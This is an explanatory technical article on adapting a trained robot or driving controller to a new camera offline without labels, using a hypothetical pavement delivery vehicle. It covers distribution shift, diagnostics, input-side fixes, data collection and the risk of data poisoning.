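# Adapting a trained controller to a new input domain offline without labels: methods, risks and re-validation

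## What it means to adapt a trained controller offline

A learned controller, or policy, is a model trained to turn sensor readings into actions or planned paths. Its training data is recorded or simulated with particular sensors, on a particular body, in particular surroundings. These make up the controller's domain because they determine its input. When any of them changes, the input no longer resembles the training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it can make a good controller drive or grasp badly.

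One response to a new input domain is offline adaptation, in which the operator takes the model out of service, changes its parameters using data recorded in the new domain, and returns it to service. Often the recordings have no labels because nobody has marked the right action for each moment. In that case, the operator has to train on a self-supervised loss, which a program can compute from the data or the model's own outputs.

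In a hypothetical example, a small delivery vehicle plans its path along pavements using a single front camera. The camera goes out of production, and the operator fits a replacement with a different lens, mounted 90 cm above the ground instead of 60 cm. The operator then records ten hours of driving at walking pace, with the old controller steering and an attendant alongside. The log holds images, wheel speeds and the commands sent, all unlabelled. The commands cannot serve as labels because the controller may have responded wrongly to the unfamiliar images. If a person had steered, the log would have contained examples of correct driving, and ordinary supervised training would have been possible. The old camera's images belong to the source domain and the new camera's to the target domain.

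### The encoder and the action head

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, divide a controller's parameters into two groups, θ = (θₑ, θₐ). The encoder πₑ turns an image o into internal features z, and the action head πₐ turns those features into an action:

π(o; θ) = πₐ(πₑ(o))

One method updates the encoder while the robot runs. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also adapts the encoder and keeps the action head frozen. The reasoning is that if the task has not changed, a head that drove well from good features will still do so. A kerb two metres ahead should produce the same features through the old camera or the new one, so only the encoder needs repair.

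Some controllers cannot be split so neatly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller built on a large model trained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes one VLA, π₀, in which the part that generates actions has its own weights but draws on the rest of the network at every layer. There is no single z at which to split π₀, so an operator who wants to freeze "the head" must first decide which parts of the network belong to it.

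### Input, dynamics and task

A badly driving vehicle does not reveal which part of its world has changed, and the answer decides whether unlabelled data can help.

When only the input changes, the images differ but the task and the vehicle's response to commands stay the same. Yoneda and colleagues explicitly assume that the source and target domains share the same dynamics and reward and differ only in their observations, including camera pose. An update without labels can in principle address such a change, as long as the new images still contain the information the controller needs.

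The camera swap is a harder case than it looks, though. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, report that most methods for adapting a model during use assume covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), does not. Raising a camera breaks that assumption. For a level camera over flat ground, a point v pixels below the horizon lies at distance

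d = f · h / v

where f is the focal length in pixels and h the camera's height. With the lens unchanged, moving from 60 to 90 cm makes the same pixel row stand for a point 1.5 times as far away. An identical picture now calls for different braking. The relation between the real scene and the right action survives the swap; the relation between the image and the right action does not.

When the dynamics change, the images may look the same, but the vehicle responds differently to a command, perhaps because of a heavier load or a wet surface. An unlabelled update can learn little about this from images alone. It can learn more from recordings that pair images with commands, because they show what each command did. Updating the encoder can compensate only indirectly, since the action head still reflects the old response, although Hansen and colleagues found gains in simulation after changing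 mass, friction and speed. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, instead update the whole policy of a legged robot, guided by a frozen critic, a network that learned during training to estimate how good an action is. An operator who bought only the controller may not have its critic. Large visual and dynamics changes together are harder still. Zhang, Zhong and Lee (2021), in *Policy Transfer across Visual and Dynamics Domain Gaps via Iterative Grounding*, observed that earlier transfer methods either failed on large gaps or handled only one of the two kinds.

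Offline adaptation without labels cannot teach the controller a new task. If the vehicle used to stop at the kerb and must now wait at the door, ten hours of unlabelled video don't contain that information. Somebody has to supply it through labels, rewards or instructions.

Authors draw these boundaries in different places. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses "domain shift" only for changes such as lighting or background on the same robot. It treats a change of robot body separately because a new body also needs calibration and safety checks. A replacement camera needs calibration too, even though the rest of the vehicle is the same.

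### Offline adaptation among its alternatives

| Approach | When the parameters change | What it needs from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Use without any change | Never | Nothing |
| Training on randomised conditions | Before first use | A good guess at what will vary |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Before return to service | Labelled examples, usually demonstrations |
| Test-time adaptation | During use | The stream of unlabelled inputs |
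| Offline adaptation | Between two periods of use | A stored set of unlabelled recordings |

Kadam and Parsa describe supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default for VLAs, and an operator who can get the labels has little reason to do without them. Randomised training is not an option for the delivery vehicle, because its controller is already trained. The method also has limits. According to Yoneda and colleagues, altering existing images cannot imitate a new camera pose, so the developer has to render the scene again from randomised positions. Hansen and colleagues note that too little randomisation does not cover the actual change, while too much requires a larger model and more training data.

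The closest match to offline adaptation in the research literature is source-free domain adaptation, which Xiao and Snoek place as an extra stage after source training and before use. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) describes such methods as offline because they need the complete target dataset and pass over it several times, whereas an online method sees each sample once. The terminology is inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) classifies the same procedure as "test-time domain adaptation", while *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls it "training-time adaptation". Hansen and colleagues use "offline" differently, for a variant in which the robot discards each update after one step. Few robot studies exactly match the last row of the table,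 so much of the relevant evidence comes from image classifiers or from robots that adapt while running.

### Why operators avoid retraining from scratch

Cost is the obvious reason to adapt a trained controller rather than train a new one, though it varies. Pretraining the VLA in *TBD-VLA* (2026) took about 1,600 GPU hours on 160,268 robot demonstrations. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports two days on eight H100 GPUs for pretraining and eight hours on the same hardware for fine-tuning on robot data. Many companies could afford either pretraining run.

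Data is the harder obstacle. Kadam and Parsa report that π₀ was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and that most industrial models train mainly on their developers' own data. An operator who bought a controller is therefore unlikely to have its training data. Even a complete copy would contain only images from the old camera.

Adaptation also affects the evidence that the old controller was safe. Developers of automated vehicles build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The missing link* (2021) calls this costly and notes that after each change to a perception component, someone must recompute or recheck the bounds on its performance. Operators are only partly justified in hoping that a small update will keep more of the evidence valid than a new model would. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists sensor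 replacement and fine-tuning among the changes after which a claim about a deployed system can lapse. Some of the delivery vehicle's evidence was therefore in doubt as soon as the technician changed the camera, before anyone updated the model. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes tracing which evidence a given change invalidates, with a camera-based braking system on a factory vehicle as its example. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for regression tests after any retraining, to show that the new version performs as well as the old one.

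### The loss an operator can lower and the loss that matters

Write J(θ) for the task loss in the target domain, the average cost of what the controller does compared with what it should do. Write L(θ) for the self-supervised loss on the recordings. A program can compute L from the images and logged commands. To compute J, someone has to supply the right actions or score the outcomes. Offline adaptation of the encoder repeats the step

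θₑ′ = θₑ − η ∇L(θₑ)

where η is a small learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. To a first approximation the step changes the task loss by

J(θ′) − J(θ) ≈ −η ⟨∇J, ∇L⟩

with both gradients taken over the encoder's parameters. If their inner product is positive, lowering L lowers J as well. If it is negative, the same step makes the driving worse while the training curve looks healthy.

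*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) proves that, for smooth, convex task losses with bounded gradients, one suitably small step on the self-supervised loss L lowers the task loss whenever the inner product of the two losses' gradients exceeds a positive threshold. In its toy example, a linear network whose task head and self-supervised head share one layer, a step helps when both heads err in the same direction and their weight vectors have a positive inner product. The proof does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex, but in tests of an image classifier on 75 sets of artificially corrupted images, the gradient inner product correlated with the improvement at 0.93, and at 0.89 when updates accumulated from image to image.

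This helps as an explanation, but the operator can hardly use it in practice, because computing ∇J requires labels the operator lacks. The operator also cannot simply estimate J from unlabelled data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no method of estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new domain works in every case without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. In their example, two clusters of data change in relative size. The same unlabelled points fit two accounts of the change with different error rates, so an estimator that is right under one is wrong under the other. Their own estimator did well on many benchmarks, but they state that it must also fail on some shifts. The proof covers only classifiers, but estimating a controller's loss is unlikely to be easier, because that loss also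 depends on where the controller's actions take it.

### What working offline gains and loses

Working offline does not close the gap between L and J, but it gives the operator time to investigate it. The updated model controls nothing until the operator releases it, so there is time to label a few hundred frames, run tests and, if necessary, discard the update and keep the old version, which is still on disk. Training can also shuffle all ten hours and go over them repeatedly, whereas a robot that learns live sees a run of strongly correlated observations, as Alfarra and colleagues note. They object that offline adaptation interrupts operation while someone gathers data. That objection is decisive for a walking robot that meets a slippery floor halfway through a job, but much weaker for a vehicle that is already in the workshop for a new camera.

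A controller adapted offline gets no corrective feedback from the live environment. A robot that adapts during use can at least observe the results of its changed behaviour, even with no reward to score them. The delivery vehicle's recordings show only the situations that the old controller got into. If the updated controller takes corners more tightly, the recordings may not include the view from there. Driving researchers meet the same problem when a stronger model supplies the training targets. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such targets are most useful in states that the model in training visits.

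### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores a model's predictions against recorded data, so a bad prediction has no effect on the next frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's actions determine what it sees next, in a simulator or on the road. The first reason *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for why the two disagree is that an open-loop test only puts the model in the expert's situations, never in those its own actions would create. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car slightly off the lane's centre, where the error accumulates until the car leaves the drivable area.

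Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for driving models. Across seven models, the distance between predicted and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since larger distances should go with worse driving, but with so few models this one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). An open-loop score that ignores that distance and instead rates things such as collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Even so, the model ranked third on that score came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overcautious driving that the simulator penalised as too slow. Eight models are too few to establish how far to trust this score.

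Even the weaker test requires some labeling for the delivery vehicle. An open-loop score is computed against a reference path, and the ten hours of data contain none until somebody labels part of them.

### The steps of the job

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the upkeep of a deployed robot as a cycle: validate, deploy, monitor, diagnose, restrict or update, revalidate. Offline adaptation occupies the second half of that cycle and leads back into the first. In order, the operator has to:

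1. find out whether the new camera has harmed the driving, and whether something simpler than changing the model would fix it;
2. record unlabelled data that covers the conditions the vehicle will work in;
3. choose a self-supervised loss, decide which parameters it may change, and save the old version;
4. run the update, and check for worse control behind a falling L and for forgetting, the loss of abilities the old version had;
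5. test the old and updated versions on the same cases, in open loop and then in closed loop;
6. return the vehicle to service under monitoring, with the old version ready to restore.

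## Deciding whether the model has to change

Training may repair the wrong part. A controller can fail behind a new camera because its weights depend on the old view. A configuration file that still holds the old lens's focal length can cause the same bad driving, and so can a lens that no longer takes in the side of the road. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, sort such failures by what would repair them:

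- In a sensing gap, the sensors do not record something the decision depends on.
- In a latency gap, the controller's output arrives after the control loop needed it.
- In a distribution gap, sensors and timing suit the model, but the scenes or the local way of driving differ from its training data.

Further training on local data can close a distribution gap, but it cannot add information the sensors never recorded or make the onboard computer faster.

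### Measuring the frozen controller

The first test runs the unchanged controller on a sample with known correct answers. The delivery vehicle's ten hours of recordings have no such answers, but the attendant can supply them by driving the vehicle by hand for half an hour. During the drive, the controller computes plans from the new camera without steering, and the attendant's path serves as the reference. Huang and colleagues recorded a hand-driven lap on a full-scale laboratory vehicle whose factory front camera covered only 24.7°, far less than the 64° or more that their candidate models were designed for. For all five models, the plans from the factory view differed from those computed from a 64° view 1.13 to 2.11 times as much on turns as on straight road, so an average over the lap would have understated the effect on turns.

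A model that plans well on a hand-driven lap may still drive badly when it steers. With two of its three camera views blacked out, one model planned paths that were a median of 0.77 m from the driven path, but it left its lane on both trips it steered. The operator therefore also needs to run supervised closed-loop trips at low speed and record where and why the attendant had to take over.

Both tests require comparing the new camera with the old one on the same routes. The technician has presumably kept the old camera and can mount it beside the new one for a lap to record the same scenes with both.

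Checks without labels take less effort, but the operator learns less from them. Huang and colleagues darkened, compressed and cropped ten minutes of logged images and measured how much the models' plans changed. They also compared each plan with the one before it. For four models, they had an expected range of frame-to-frame instability from benchmark data. All four exceeded their range on the team's vehicle, so the team did not use this measure to exclude any model.

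How much an update could help also depends on how much performance the controller has lost in the new domain. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that when driving models adapted during use under heavy artificial image noise, larger initial errors tended to shrink more, but some scenarios got worse. If a vehicle still drives almost as well as before, an update can improve it only slightly and could damage a working controller.

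### How large the drops can be

Much of the evidence on camera changes comes from simulated robot arms. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took tasks from the LIBERO manipulation benchmark and varied one factor at a time, such as the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. They summarise the worst results as a fall from 95% success to below 30%. The individual results for a changed camera vary more than that:

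| Model | Success, original camera (%) | Success, changed camera (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed and wrist cameras | 97.1 | 59.7 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 |

Of the six models that started above 90%, three fell below 30% and three stayed near 60%. Fei and colleagues credit the wrist camera, whose position on the arm did not change. The delivery vehicle has no second camera. But some of the benchmark's shifts are much larger than a new mounting bracket would cause, with the camera moving to as much as twice its original distance, or around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°.

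Published performance drops are a poor guide to any particular installation. In *Homeward*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified π₀ on the finished benchmark's 1,599 camera variants, and it succeeded in 68.0% of them, whereas Fei and colleagues had reported 13.8%. The two groups' results for OpenVLA-OFT were much closer, at 62.5% and 56.4%. Newer models also do better overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% across all seven kinds of change for a model with no extra training, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, though it notes that its method does not by itself resolve viewpoint shifts.

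A change of vehicle body can reduce a controller's performance as much as a change of camera. In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) tested TransFuser++, a driving model trained only on one simulated saloon car, on other vehicles in the CARLA simulator. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. TransFuser++ scored 80.27 on its own car. It averaged 19.31 across the 27 vehicles used to train Oh and Park's own method, and 28.77 across 31 others, including vehicles held back from that training and vehicles with randomly drawn physical properties. On the other vehicles, it completed about half of each route on average.

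### Finding the cause

The code around the model should be checked first. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop driving benchmark, and found that its default control code could replace a model's own steering with an angle towards the next route point. The route points could also differ substantially from those in the model's training data. Anyone who watched only the resulting driving would have blamed the network. On the delivery vehicle, a changed image crop or a delayed timestamp could also lead the operator to blame the model wrongly.

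Some controllers take the camera's calibration as an input, so an outdated calibration file is a serious fault. *G³VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a version of π₀, which succeeded in 87.0% of LIBERO tasks with correct calibration, against 84.6% for plain π₀. With random calibration values, success fell to 79.2%, below the plain model. Small errors, such as 1 cm in position or 2% in focal length, lowered success by only 0.4 points. An operator who forgot to replace the file might wrongly conclude that the model needed retraining.

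Latency has to be measured on the vehicle, from the camera image to the finished plan. One model that Huang and colleagues drove with took 1.03 s to compute a plan, but the median time from image to plan was 1.50 s because the software also had to reproject, encode and decode images and wait for the next frame. In simulation, a leading driving model collided on 80 to 90% of routes when its plans had to arrive within 500 ms. Fine-tuning changed another model's latency by only 0.18%.

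A narrower lens can create a sensing gap. At the same pixel count, cropping the image shifted the driving models' plans 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution did. On turns, the vehicle's position two seconds ahead fell outside a moderately cropped image 79.7% of the time. Fine-tuning with labels removed most of the error added by a crop that kept 60% of each image dimension, as long as the encoder was not frozen. With a crop that kept 30%, the error remaining after fine-tuning was 77% as large as the entire improvement that fine-tuning had made on uncropped images.

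What remains may be learned dependence on the old view, which can be tested by giving the frozen controller that view again. Lyu and colleagues did this in simulation, using exact depth and camera positions to re-render each displaced image from the original viewpoint. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 79.7% to 90.4% on one group of tasks and from 35.3% to 76.1% on a group of longer tasks. Under a displaced camera, the first movement pointed within 1 to 4° of the right direction but was 17 to 28% off in length. Re-rendering cut the length error to between 3 and 10%. Errors mainly in length are to be expected from a controller that has learned to judge distance from one camera position, as the delivery vehicle's has.

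The vehicle's operator can run the same test without rendering anything by using the lap recorded with both cameras. If the plans from the old camera still match the driven path and those from the new one do not, the camera is the cause. If neither set matches, something else has changed too, perhaps the load or the season. Testing one cause at a time can underestimate their combined effect. Fei and colleagues also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs and found that the combinations did more harm than the separate effects predicted.

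### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Recalibration is the cheapest remedy. It corrects every component that reads the calibration and also allows the operator to warp new images towards the old view. Suppose a point has coordinates X in the new camera's frame and X′ = RX + t in the old one's, where R is a rotation and t a shift. If the point lies on a plane nᵀX = d, the matrix

H = K_old (R + t nᵀ/d) K_new⁻¹

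takes its pixel in the new image to its pixel in the old one. K holds a camera's focal length and image centre, n is the plane's normal and d its distance from the new camera. If only the lens or the direction has changed, t is zero, and the warp is exact for everything that both cameras can record. Huang and colleagues used a warp of this kind after adding a 102° camera to their vehicle: they reprojected its images to the 64° view that the models expected. The model they selected then completed four of five trips on a 143 m route with its weights unchanged.

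Raising the camera makes t non-zero, so the warp is correct only for the chosen plane. If the delivery vehicle keeps the same lens, the warp moves each ground pixel to two thirds of its former distance below the horizon, which restores the old relation between pixel row and distance. But it misplaces anything above the ground. A mark 60 cm up a bollard would have appeared on the old camera's horizon, but the warp leaves it below the horizon. In the arm experiments by Lyu and colleagues, such errors outweighed the benefit, and the single-plane warp lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 79.7% to 70.8% even with perfect knowledge of the camera positions.

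Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, replace the warp with LVSM, a neural network that generates the image a camera in a given position would record. The operator first calibrates the old and new cameras in one coordinate frame. Then, at every control step:

1. the current cameras record their images;
2. LVSM generates the corresponding images for the old positions and lenses;
3. the frozen controller computes an action from the generated images;
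4. the robot carries it out.

Generating two views took about 37 ms on a desktop graphics card. Across the four LIBERO task groups, the largest shifts of the fixed camera, up to 15 cm and 60°, left the VLA π₀.₅ with 45.0% success, and LVSM raised this to 92.5%. OpenVLA-OFT gained less, from 46.2% to 77.8%. On the group with the longest tasks, Heo and colleagues compared several ways of restoring the view for π₀.₅:

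| Treatment of the image | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0 |
| Single-plane warp | 31.7 |
| Reprojection with exact simulator depth | 81.1 |
| LVSM as released | 33.2 |
| LVSM fine-tuned on simulated images | 88.6 |

Heo and colleagues call the method "zero-shot" because it needs no new demonstrations or controller training. But in simulation LVSM needed fine-tuning on images from 491 scenes, and without that fine-tuning the method did worse than doing nothing. On a real arm, the released LVSM kept success comparable to that from the training view in four tasks with ten runs each, although only one of the two input views had changed. Heo and colleagues expect failures when a single camera has to supply a distant view or when objects hide large areas. The delivery vehicle has a single camera, and none of these experiments took place outdoors.

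Lyu and colleagues estimate the new camera's position and the scene's depth with VGGT, a pretrained 3D model, so the camera needs no calibration. Used as released, VGGT lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 79.7% to 72.8%, because it tore and scattered the moving arm in the re-rendered image. Drawing the arm separately from its measured joint angles raised the rate to 91.4%. A pavement vehicle has no such measurements for the pedestrians and cyclists that move in its view. The method also adds about 0.21 s to each controller call, during which a vehicle at walking pace travels about 30 cm. When the estimated change in the camera is tiny, the software passes the original image through unchanged, and this feature is still worth copying.

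The operator can retune the code that turns the model's planned path into steering and braking. TransFuser++ passes its path to a fixed feedback controller, and Oh and Park did not test whether retuning only that controller would have recovered some of the lost score. Tracking a path can also help a controller tolerate delay. On the laboratory vehicle, one model finished all three trips when its plans were delayed by an extra second, but both trips with two extra seconds of delay ended in a takeover.

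### Robustness that has to be trained in

Oh and Park's adapter keeps TransFuser++'s encoder frozen and adds a module that receives the vehicle's mass, dimensions, wheelbase and engine data. It raised the average score from 19.31 to 78.21 on the vehicles it had trained on and from 28.77 to 63.02 on unseen vehicles. But training required about a million frames with expert paths from 27 vehicles, far more data than an operator with one vehicle and an unlabelled log has. A large truck scored only 30.37, and 37,000 labelled frames from that truck raised its score to 61.90. Two competing adapters, trained on the same data, did worse on the unseen vehicles than TransFuser++ with no adapter.

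Geometric conditioning also has to come from the developer. Peng and colleagues compute the viewing direction of each pixel, K⁻¹(x, y, 1)ᵀ, and add it to the image features before the encoder. Further layers use the cameras' known positions to relate their views. The developer trains these layers first and then the whole controller on demonstrations. After training on 16 viewpoints, π₀ with these additions reached 87.0% on eight new ones, against 80.6% for plain π₀ with the same training data. Plain π₀ lost only 5.5 points on the new viewpoints, so varied training images probably account for much of the robustness. On a real robot, the additions helped π₀ pour nuts from new viewpoints but made no difference when it moved test tubes, though each condition had only 12 trials.

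Other retraining results partly support that reading. After Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses. *InfiNoVA* (2026) reports that training on synthesised viewpoints recovered about 57% of the performance that a single-view policy lost when its camera moved.

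Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, makes the most ambitious claim. *Waabi demonstrates zero-shot AI transfer across autonomous truck platforms* (Awan, 2026) reports the company's statement that a system trained on a Peterbilt 579 drove a Volvo VNL Autonomous on highways and city streets without fine-tuning or new data, simulated or real. If so, it did far better than TransFuser++ did in simulation. But the article gives no mileage, count of interventions or comparison with the Peterbilt, and it quotes only Waabi's chief executive and the president of its partner, Volvo Autonomous Solutions. An operator cannot tell from this company claim how another controller would perform on another vehicle.

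### Choosing between the input and the weights

A remedy at the input can be switched off, and it leaves the controller's abilities with the old view intact. Changing the weights puts those abilities at risk. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,667 labelled local samples after it had completed all five of its trips. Its error on held-out recordings fell, and it then drifted out of its lane on both trips. Two trips are few, but they are enough to rule out treating an update as harmless. The order of checks below follows from that:

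1. **Does the new sensor record what the task needs?** If crossing traffic falls outside the image, the operator should change the lens, add a camera or restrict the vehicle to routes where the missing view does not matter. Otherwise it should not deploy.
2. **Do the calibration, the surrounding code and the timing work?** Any fault here calls for a repair and a second measurement, before anyone considers the weights.
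3. **Does the frozen controller still plan well from the old camera's images?** If it does, and a warp or re-rendering comes close to those images, an input-side fix is the better choice. It must beat the untreated image in closed loop, with its own delay included.
4. **Do the new images differ mainly in appearance, such as colour or blur?** If the information is still there and the right action for each scene is the same, a self-supervised update is a reasonable candidate, provided that the operator keeps some labelled driving aside to check it.
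5. **Has the right action changed, or does the vehicle respond differently even after retuning?** These findings favour labelled fine-tuning. So does easy access to labels, for instance from an attendant who can drive the vehicle by hand for ten hours.
6. **Does any version pass supervised closed-loop trips?** If none does, or the operator has no safe way to run them, the vehicle stays out of service.

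For the delivery vehicle, the new height can probably be corrected in the input, while the new sensor's colours and sharpness may require updating the model. The operator should try correcting the input first, because an update trained on the raw images would have to compensate for both the height and the sensor changes.

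## Collecting unlabelled data from the new domain

The controller can adapt to the new sensor's colours and sharpness only from the recordings, so their contents matter as much as the choice of loss. Unrecorded situations do not affect the loss, and a fault present in all the recordings looks like part of the new domain.

### Who drives during the recording

What the camera sees depends on where the vehicle goes, and so on who steers. Liu and Cao (2025), in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, write the share of time that a controller π spends in a state x, such as a position, heading and speed, as

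p(x | π) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(xₖ = x | π)

where k counts time steps and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Recordings are on-policy for a controller if it drove while the camera recorded, and off-policy if a person or another controller did.

The delivery vehicle's ten-hour log is on-policy for the old controller, which drove without correcting for the camera's height. Leaving aside any effect of the new lens, this made the vehicle stop 1.5 m from a kerb instead of 1 m. The log therefore contains many views from 1.5 m and hardly any from closer in, except where the attendant took over. It is off-policy for an updated controller that stops at the correct distance, and it lacks most of the close views that controller will depend on.

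If a person drives instead of the controller, the log shows a vehicle that keeps to the middle of the pavement and stops smoothly. It omits the states that the controller will reach through its own errors, such as being half a metre off its line and pointing at a wall. However, the person's steering can serve as labels.

The operator can combine data from the attendant's driving with data from the controller's own driving. The attendant can deliberately drive off-centre and then recover, which adds views that careful driving leaves out. After a first update, the updated controller can drive for an hour under supervision, and the operator can add that hour to the data for a second update. The height correction should be on throughout, because it changes both the images and the driving.

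There is some evidence that off-policy data can be enough. Liu and Cao used a racing simulator with tracks of the same shape but very different appearance, and trained the encoder to produce matching features for matching vehicle states. The target data were 128 to 2,048 images, each paired with the vehicle's state but no expert action. Under three different distributions of states, the resulting controllers drove about as far without a collision as one trained with expert corrections on the target track, or farther. Performance remained good with only 256 images. In a harder test, a slow, cautious controller collected the target data for a policy that had to race, and the policy still drove fast and stably.

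Several conditions made the track an easier case than the pavement. A slow lap covers the same course as a fast one, so no part of it was missing. The method compares images taken in similar states, which makes it less sensitive to how often each state occurs. However, the delivery vehicle logs only wheel speeds and commands, not its position on the pavement. Liu and Cao also kept training on expert-labelled driving from the source domain, which an operator who bought a controller cannot do.

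Their theorem offers less support than the experiments. It bounds the target loss J_t by

J_t ≤ J_s + α √( (2γ / (1 − γ)) · (L + σ) )

where J_s is the source loss, α the largest loss possible, L the mismatch between features for the same state, and σ the difference between the two domains' images for the same state. Nothing in the bound requires on-policy data from the target domain. But with γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198, so the bound falls below α, which no loss can exceed anyway, only if L + σ is less than about 0.005. Tracks that look drastically different are unlikely to meet that condition.

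### Rare events and repeated frames

Suppose that a child runs out from between parked cars once per 50 hours on average. If such events are independent, the chance that ten hours of recording contain none is

P(none) = e^(−10/50) = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

If an event occurs once every 50 hours on average, a 95% chance of recording at least one takes 50 · ln 20 ≈ 150 hours. With ten different kinds of event at this rate, a ten-hour log will contain fewer than two of the ten kinds on average. Real events also cluster, for example around the end of the school day. If they came in bursts of five, one burst every 250 hours, the average rate would be the same, but the chance that a ten-hour log misses them all would rise from 82% to 96%.

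Recording an event only once doesn't help much. A ten-hour log at ten frames per second has 360,000 frames, and a five-second event fills 50 of them, or 0.014%. An update that damages the features for those 50 frames barely changes the average loss. The operator should list the situations that matter, count them in the log, and stage the missing ones where safe, for instance by having a colleague push an empty pram across the path. Repeating rare frames during training gives them more weight, but it also changes the proportions of situations, which can distort feature alignment.

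The other 359,950 frames contain less information than their number suggests. At walking pace the vehicle moves about 14 cm between frames, so neighbouring images are nearly identical. If some measured quantity has a correlation of ρ between consecutive frames, and that correlation decays geometrically with distance in time, then n frames determine its average about as well as

n_eff ≈ n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

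independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, the 360,000 frames are worth about 1,800. Shuffling changes their order but not this number. Another lap of the same street adds little, whereas an hour in the rain or on an unfamiliar route adds a lot.

Because frames in the log are correlated, the operator should hold out whole days or routes for testing. If the operator picks test frames at random instead, almost every one will have a near-copy in the training set, and the test result will look better than it should.

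### Sensor faults

A fingerprint on the lens during the first six hours appears in more than half of the log. The update adapts to the fingerprint along with the new colours, and when somebody cleans the lens, the controller again receives images unlike those it adapted to. Condensation, stuck exposure or duplicated frames can cause the same problem. If the loss uses the logged commands, a clock error between camera and wheels makes the encoder learn a false relation between images and commands.

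Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, show how sensitive an update can be to bad images. They tested DUA, a method that adapts a model during use by re-estimating only the means and variances that some of its layers use to rescale their inputs. Ten images with added random noise lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.20% to 41.83%. They designed the noise as an attack, but a defective sensor can also produce noisy images. DUA updates after every image, so ten bad frames would do far less damage in an offline update that uses 360,000 frames. However, a fault lasting six hours would affect too many frames to be diluted by the good ones.

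In another test, they adapted classifiers to one kind of image corruption, such as blur, and evaluated them on another, such as fog. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Adapting to recordings made under the wrong conditions may therefore reduce accuracy even when the camera works properly.

Simple checks catch many faults before training. The attendant can photograph the same printed chart at the start and end of each session, and a script can look for irregular frame intervals, repeated images and regions that never change.

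### Who could corrupt the data on purpose

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves badly. Several parties handle the delivery vehicle's log and could alter it: the attendant, whoever copies the storage card, the company that hosts the files and perhaps a contractor who filters them. A stranger could also poison the data without access to the log, by putting a misleading object beside the route. If the operator adds recordings from a public collection, any contributor to that collection could poison the data too.

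An attacker can try to poison a model that adapts live just by submitting inputs to it, but Cong and colleagues explain why this is harder than poisoning ordinary training. A live method usually sees each input once and changes few parameters, and the attacker controls neither the order of the inputs nor what other users submit. In ordinary training, the model sees the poisoned samples many times, and they can affect all of its weights.

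A model that adapts during operation can recover when good inputs follow bad ones. In one test with DUA, a classifier that received 500 poisoned images and then 500 clean ones reached 66.17% accuracy on blurred images, but only 44.43% when the order was reversed. A model adapted offline, like one trained in the ordinary way, keeps what it learned from bad data until someone replaces it, but the operator has time to inspect the data before adapting the model.

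### What the poisoning experiments measured

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and their accuracy losses do not translate into a number of driving errors.

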